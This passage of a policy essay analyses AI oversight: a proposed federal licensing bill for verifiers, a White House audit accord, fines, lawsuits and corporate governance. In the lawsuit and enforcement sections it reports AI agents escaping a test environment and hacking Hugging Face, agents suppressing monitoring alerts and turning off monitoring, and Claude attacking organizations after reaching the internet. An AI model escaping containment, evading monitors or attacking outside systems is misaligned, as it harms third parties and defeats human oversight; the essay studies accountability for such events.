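*expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe*

Take a model with an expected benefit of $2 billion that could cause a loss of $1 trillion. The two sides are equal when the probability is $2 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 0.2 percent. Two IVOs with slightly different estimates could reach opposite verdicts:

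| | IVO A | IVO B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected benefit | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Verdict | Adequate | Inadequate |

The under secretary would learn only slowly from experience which IVO was right. If these are yearly probabilities, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 percent on A's estimate and 96 percent on B's. A quiet decade would therefore be little evidence for either estimate, and a lenient IVO would probably keep its license for years if the under secretary waited for a disaster. But the bill lets the under secretary order another assessment before then to check the findings of the first. If a second IVO disagreed, both would at least have to explain their estimates.

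The verdict also depends on the expected benefit, which the developer knows most about and has a reason to exaggerate. If the benefit were $5 billion, the break-even probability would rise to 0.5 percent and both IVOs would approve the model. If it were $100 billion, the break-even probability would be 10 percent. Few people would accept a 10 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe for a product worth $100 billion, even though the expected values balance.

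The bill also doesn't say how to weigh lives against money. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model has a 0.2 percent chance of killing 100,000 people. An IVO that values a life at $5 million would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and pass the model, while one that uses $15 million would calculate $3 billion and fail it.

The standard also lets an IVO approve a model that lacks a cheap safeguard. If a $10 million filter would halve IVO A's estimate of 0.1 percent, it would reduce the expected loss by $500 million. IVO A could still approve the model without the filter because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Requiring every safeguard that is worth its cost would correct this.

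A reasonable defense of the standard is that any rule short of a ban accepts some risk, and this one makes assessors consider what people would lose if a useful model stayed off the market. A vaguer rule against "unreasonable" risk would leave assessors to make the same trade-off with less guidance. Congress could instead cap the probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefit. US nuclear regulators use such a guideline, under which serious damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Under a cap, a developer would gain nothing by exaggerating a model's benefits, but IVOs would still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

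### Who bears the loss

Most of the benefit of a model goes to its developer and customers, while a catastrophe could hurt people who have never used it. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion would keep $500 million of the $2 billion benefit. It can't lose more than it is worth, so if IVO B's 0.4 percent estimate is right, its own expected loss is at most $400 million. The developer could therefore expect to profit from releasing the model, even though society's expected loss would be twice its gain.

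The bill's standard partly corrects for this, since the IVO has to count losses to everyone. But it also lets customers' gains offset other people's losses, without compensation or consent. An IVO could report who would benefit and who would be harmed, though the bill doesn't require it.

Affected people would have very little say in the metrics. They could comment on the licensing rules, because the bill requires the normal federal rulemaking procedure. But each IVO would propose its own metrics, and the under secretary would approve them with advice from experts. The bill does not require anyone to publish an IVO's plan or invite comments on it.

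The under secretary could improve this process without new legislation by publishing the proposed metrics for comment before granting a license. Experts could also estimate the risk, and a panel of ordinary citizens could advise on how much of it is acceptable.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea behind licensed verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that a government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that compete to achieve them. Companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licenses of those that fail.

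The FRONTIER Act adopts the licenses, the choice of provider and the threat of revocation. Its IVOs could recommend changes but not impose them, so they would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators.

A bigger difference is what the government can observe. A regulatory market could work well for self-driving cars, for example, because accidents are common enough to count. The government could set a maximum accident rate and drop any private regulator whose clients exceeded it. Nobody can count catastrophes this way, so the government would have to judge an IVO by its methods, which competition was supposed to make unnecessary.

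The best argument for competing verifiers is speed. If an IVO learned that hackers make ten attempts at a task, it could quickly stop testing models with a single attempt, while a legislature might need a year or more to change a test written into law. Different IVOs could also try different methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, which is a good reason not to fix one official test now. That difficulty also makes the under secretary's job harder, because the under secretary must find every element of a plan adequate before granting a license.

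A public agency with expert staff could also change its tests quickly, as the UK's AI Security Institute can, so speed does not require competition between verifiers. Competition adds variety and some pressure to keep costs down, but it also lets developers look for the verifier that suits them best.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer can benefit from shopping around even if every IVO is honest. Suppose a model is too risky, and each of five IVOs has an independent 20 percent chance of mistakenly approving it. If the government assigns one IVO, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer can get preliminary opinions from all five and then hire the most favorable, the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

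The bill calls for rules against conflicts of interest, but it does not stop a developer from sounding out several IVOs or replacing one after a harsh report. X replaced the auditor that had criticized it under the EU's Digital Services Act. IVOs would also have few possible clients. If three IVOs shared six very large developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its clients if one left.

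Credit-rating agencies are a close precedent. They register with the US government and judge how likely borrowers are to default. The borrowers who issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. This doesn't prove that issuers shopping for favorable ratings caused the errors, since many investors who were not paid by issuers also misjudged the housing market.

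Changes in who paid the rating agencies provide better evidence. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower on average until it started charging issuers, then rose to about the level of Moody's.

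More competition among rating agencies did not solve the problem. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

Competition can also reward strictness when a good grade from a strict rater is worth paying for. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied S&P's entry into the market for rating insurance companies, where A.M. Best was the established agency. S&P set stricter standards for comparable ratings, and stronger insurers sought its rating to distinguish themselves. The same might happen with IVOs if insurers or large customers cared which one had approved a model. But if developers only want to satisfy the law, they have no reason to choose a stricter IVO.

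Financial audits provide similar evidence. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, Lennox (2000) estimated that more British companies would have received unfavorable audit reports if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. This suggests that companies' choices helped them avoid criticism.

Supervision seems to help even when companies choose their own auditors. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, but not all foreign governments let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors who were not. This supports the bill's plan to license IVOs and recheck their work.

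The most direct evidence on whether it matters who chooses the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and their work was subject to random checks. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone.

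The FRONTIER Act includes checks on IVOs but lets each developer choose its own. Congress could have the under secretary assign IVOs and pay them from fees on developers. IVOs could still compete if those whose findings held up under rechecking received more assignments. If there are only a few IVOs, the under secretary might sometimes have to assign one that lacks the right expertise, but the bill already lets IVOs subcontract to specialists.

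### Support for the bill and its prospects

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's promise that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, called it the most complete federal framework yet. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. Both groups want a larger role for outside verifiers, so their approval is unsurprising.

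The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk, so Illinois might be unable to enforce its yearly audit requirement. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the earlier draft as written but said that a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Purser thinks the FRONTIER Act narrowed those limits.

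Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The point about records is a good one. Developers and IVOs would have to keep assessment reports and the supporting material for at least five years, but the bill has no detailed rules on what staff must write down when they test or release a model, so an IVO may have no record of those decisions to inspect.

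The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

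### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary, so it needed no vote in Congress. It has four main commitments:

- an internal team to monitor risks and deal with them
- internal controls on how models behave
- outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work
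- an independent committee of the company's board to review the findings and the response

The accord set no dates. On December 3, officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
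| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents gained this kind of access to Hugging Face's systems in July, so the companies and the government have at least agreed on a relevant problem.

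### What the companies have not promised

The accord leaves four important matters open.

It does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or what level of safety is good enough. The companies will write the internal standards themselves.

*Completion.* The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but, as Stan notes, the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

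*Publication.* The December commitments do not oblige a company to publish the auditor's report or give it to the government.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

Two companies could therefore both meet the December deadline even if one hired a large team to test all its models by March, including those that only employees use, and the other paid a consultant to review a single policy document by 2029.

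In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight and called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the moment "historic and consequential". The companies benefit from public confidence in their products and from an agreement that lets them choose the auditor.

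Besides safety, the administration wants the task force to help secure America's lead in AI, and Trump had earlier dismissed the technology's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Officials who want companies to move quickly may hesitate to ask for a slow and thorough audit. But the task force did get the companies to accept dates, which the original accord lacked.

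Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of assessors' work. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules. Her criticism is still sound, since anyone can check it against the commitments. Her remedies deserve more caution, because requiring accreditation could exclude capable research groups that have never worked as auditors.

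The two plans give different people control over the test:

| | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The company |
| Who sets the measure? | The developer, above a federal minimum | The IVO, with the under secretary's approval | The company and its auditor |
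| Who gathers the evidence? | The auditor | The IVO | The company's internal team and its auditor |
| Who sees it? | Federal officials, and the public after redactions | The under secretary, and the public after redactions | The company and its board committee |
| Who can act on it? | The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | The under secretary and the attorneys general, or the secretary of commerce in an emergency | The company and its board |

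An auditor who reports to the board committee reaches people with power over the company, and directors who have received a written warning can't later claim ignorance. But directors answer mainly to shareholders, so the committee doesn't act for the public.

The accord's great advantage is speed. Its auditors should be in place by the end of 2026, while the first IVO might not report until 2029 even if Congress acted early in 2027. The signatories could make much better use of that time by publishing their contracts with the auditors, including the systems covered, the criteria, the fee and the date of the final report. Outsiders could then judge whether the audit was worth waiting for, and other companies would find it harder to hire an auditor on less demanding terms.

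## Who can impose consequences on a developer

An auditor hired under the White House accord can tell a company's board about a fault, but can't make anyone fix it. Attorneys general, the European Commission, courts and owners have stronger powers, and they work from different standards and evidence. Anthropic's owners include an unusual trust that elects most of the company's board.

| | State attorney general | European Commission | Injured person | Anthropic's trust |
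|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Legislators, and the developer through its own promises | The AI Act, with a code of practice as a guide | Judges and juries, mostly from earlier cases | The company's charter and the trustees |
| Who gathers the evidence? | The attorney general, by subpoena | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Both sides, with a court's help | The company, which reports to its board |
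| Who sees it? | The attorney general and the court | The Commission | Both sides, and the public in open court | Directors and trustees |
| What can follow? | Penalties, and changes if a judge orders them | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of a model | Compensation | Removal of most directors |

### Fines and revenue

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's attorney general can also seek civil penalties. The EU's AI Act caps penalties at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The €15 million cap applies only to companies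 with turnover below €500 million.

Most state duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. The leading developers are much bigger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $67 billion, or four quarters like Anthropic's third |
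|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0015% |
| New York, a later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.0045% |
| EU: 3% or €15 million | At least 3% | 3%, or about $2 billion |

Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping a safeguard that its safety framework promises. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. A $2 billion fine would outweigh the saving even if the chance of being caught were 2 percent, because the expected fine would be $40 million.

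The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. A court might count one broken promise once, or once for every model released in breach of it. In consumer cases, the count can matter more than the limit per violation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court treated each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion.

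### Demanding records and restricting models

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers besides fines. It can require a developer to hand over documents, and can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information, up to the same maximum as for other fines. It can impose any fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

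A US attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. But the state frontier laws rely on civil penalties, so an attorney general who wants a model restricted generally has to persuade a judge to order it, often under an older law.

Withdrawing a product would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. An order would have to cover how a company tests models as well as what it sells.

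### What emerged about the break-in

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, 2026, and later published technical reports and allowed METR to investigate.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

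OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counts as losing control. For example, opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a hospital database might each count as one incident.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under two general laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, although it knew its safeguards were inadequate. To win on this point, the state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive reasonable people, but not that anyone believed them and lost money.

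The other claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or safe roads. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who uses an internet-connected computer. If the court agrees, it can order OpenAI to remove the danger. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits it made from the practices.

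Nuisance suits against whole industries have had mixed results. California courts held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use in homes, and three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state had stretched nuisance law too far. Bonta's case is not about selling a lawful product, which should help him. But he still has to show a continuing danger to the public, not just a wrong done to Hugging Face and a few other victims.

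The title page of the complaint cites the unfair-competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. State officials had already said the break-in fell below that law's reporting threshold. SB 53 could still matter, because an unfair-competition claim can be based on a violation of another law. Bonta alleges OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published safety framework, failing to follow them may also have violated SB 53.

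Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair as a matter of priorities, but if every major lab has identified the challenge, it is harder to argue that nobody could have expected the problem.

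Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. These measures may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they don't address the allegation about what the company knew before July.

The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A judge can settle this by ordering OpenAI to produce specific records, which METR had no power to do.

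Other states are also suing OpenAI. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Most of their claims concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, and false assurances of safety. The attorneys general also cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in, and Iowa added a separate count on testing autonomous agents.

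### Europe's research exemption

The European Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organizations after reaching the internet during testing. The EU's AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

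*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, based on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An attack on another company's servers has real effects, but nobody intended these agents to attack outsiders, so the exemption may still apply.

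The Commission has a better argument. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. On this reading, the violation would be a poor assessment of the risks of testing, and Stanciuc's account suggests that officials are considering this approach. The agents at OpenAI were using experimental versions, and the companies could reply that the duty applies only to models already on the market, so a court may have to decide.

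### What an injured person has to prove

The state frontier laws leave enforcement to attorneys general. Among people harmed by a violation, only employees who suffer retaliation can sue under these laws. Others have to rely on general law.

For negligence, an injured person usually has to prove four things: the developer owed a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable care, that failure caused the injury, and the injury involved a loss the law recognizes. A well-known test for reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if

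*cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose better isolation of test agents would cost $2 million and reduce the chance of a $100 million loss from 6 percent to 1 percent. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, which is more than the cost, so failing to improve the isolation would be negligent. This test applies to each safeguard separately, unlike the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk standard.

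Product liability concerns the product more than the developer's conduct. The injured person generally has to show that a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury. A design may be defective if a safer and practical alternative existed. US courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output.

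An EU directive that applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. This would help someone who cannot prove how a model failed without the developer's records.

Neither kind of claim would help the refused loan applicant much. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the EU directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. The applicant would have a better chance with a claim under credit or discrimination law, probably against the bank.

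Because the frontier law gives private parties no right to sue, nobody else can enforce it directly if the attorney general is busy or unwilling. Victims of a broken safety promise cannot collect the state's penalty, and if they sue on other grounds, they have to prove causation and loss, which the attorney general may not need to do. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that a single enforcer applies the rules consistently and spares developers from fighting hundreds of weak suits over paperwork.

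Private plaintiffs can partly get around this restriction by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law if the practice cost them money or property, though they can get only court orders and restitution. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization may meet the loss requirement if it diverted resources to fight the practice.

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge may hesitate to stop an industry at the request of four organizations, especially when legislators have chosen to require disclosure rather than impose a ban.

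However, their case identifies a limit of compensation. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. If a developer and its insurers can pay $100 billion and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses, so only rules or orders that take effect before the catastrophe could protect them.

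### How each side can use an audit

An audit report can help either side in these cases. Suppose an auditor in Illinois finds that a developer skipped a required test, and the developer releases the model anyway. If the model later causes the kind of harm the test was meant to detect, the report is good evidence that the developer knew of the fault and could have prevented the injury. A prosecutor or claimant could also cite a vague finding to justify a request for the records behind it.

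A favorable audit report supports the developer's claim that it took reasonable care. How much it helps depends on which rules and models the auditor examined. Claimants may ask the court for passages the developer redacted.

Both sides in California already use OpenAI's disclosures this way. Pusateri cites the technical and independent reports as evidence of openness, while Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

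### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Owners and directors can act without proving that anyone broke the law. Anthropic began public trading on November 19, 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

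Two special shares determine who controls the company:

- *Class T* belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.
- *Class F* belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

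Public shareholders can therefore lose even if all of them vote the same way. The main exception is a deadlock among the founders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' votes then split in the same proportions as the public's, so a proposal with 60 percent of the public vote would get 60 percent overall. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

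The founders' control of Anthropic does not depend on how much of it they own. Lichtenberg's figures imply that they hold about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their share, which would leave them together with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the vote.

In Bovens's terms, the trust could be a forum to which Anthropic's directors answer, because it can remove most of them. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trust objected to a model's release, it would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

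The trustees are not accountable to the public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the trust agreement was not public and the trustees chose their own successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Their experience may make them good judges of public risk, but people affected by Anthropic's models cannot question or dismiss them.

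The public has no vote over the founders either, though the stock market listing gives some shareholders a way to challenge the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors of a public benefit corporation who fail to balance the required interests, but in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Affected people who own no shares cannot sue on these grounds, and courts give informed, disinterested directors wide discretion. A shareholder would have a stronger case over a false statement in the prospectus, because securities law makes such statements directly punishable.

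Formal authority may also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted and investors objected. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted for it left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they replaced the board and the staff threatened to leave. They could strengthen their position by publishing in advance which findings would lead them to remove directors.

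### Whether penalties discourage candor

Companies that expect punishment have a reason to investigate less and write less down. Attorneys general have quoted OpenAI's own disclosures against it, which supports this concern and may discourage rivals from publishing similar reports.

The effect depends on how a law treats incidents that a company reports itself. If the fine is *D* for a reported incident and *H* for a hidden one, and officials discover hidden incidents with probability *q*, reporting is cheaper when

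*D < q × H*

If a company faces a $1 million fine whether or not it reports an incident, and an unreported incident has a 30 percent chance of being discovered, it expects to pay $1 million if it reports and $300,000 if it doesn't. Reporting would become the less expensive choice if the fine for reported incidents were cut to $200,000, or if the fine for hidden ones were raised above about $3.3 million.

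US aviation has long used this approach. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Environmental regulation provides more direct evidence about companies. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a federal program that reduced penalties for companies that disclosed their own violations. Leniency worked alongside enforcement. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

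Disclosure duties have a poor record when regulators don't enforce them. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish results within a year, and regulators can fine them more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had reported only 41 percent of 4,209 trials on time, and regulators had not fined anyone.

### Whether penalties discourage innovation

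Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage invention. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell after US states limited doctors' and hospitals' liability, perhaps because providers had less reason to buy safer equipment. But in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they found that patents for new medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits increased the liability risk for companies that supplied the materials.

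AI developers resemble those suppliers in that many other companies build products on their models. A developer that feared unlimited liability for every customer's use might refuse to serve hospitals or small firms. That is a good reason to divide liability according to who controlled the risk. Such a division would give OpenAI little protection from liability for the break-in, since OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and was responsible for containing the agents.
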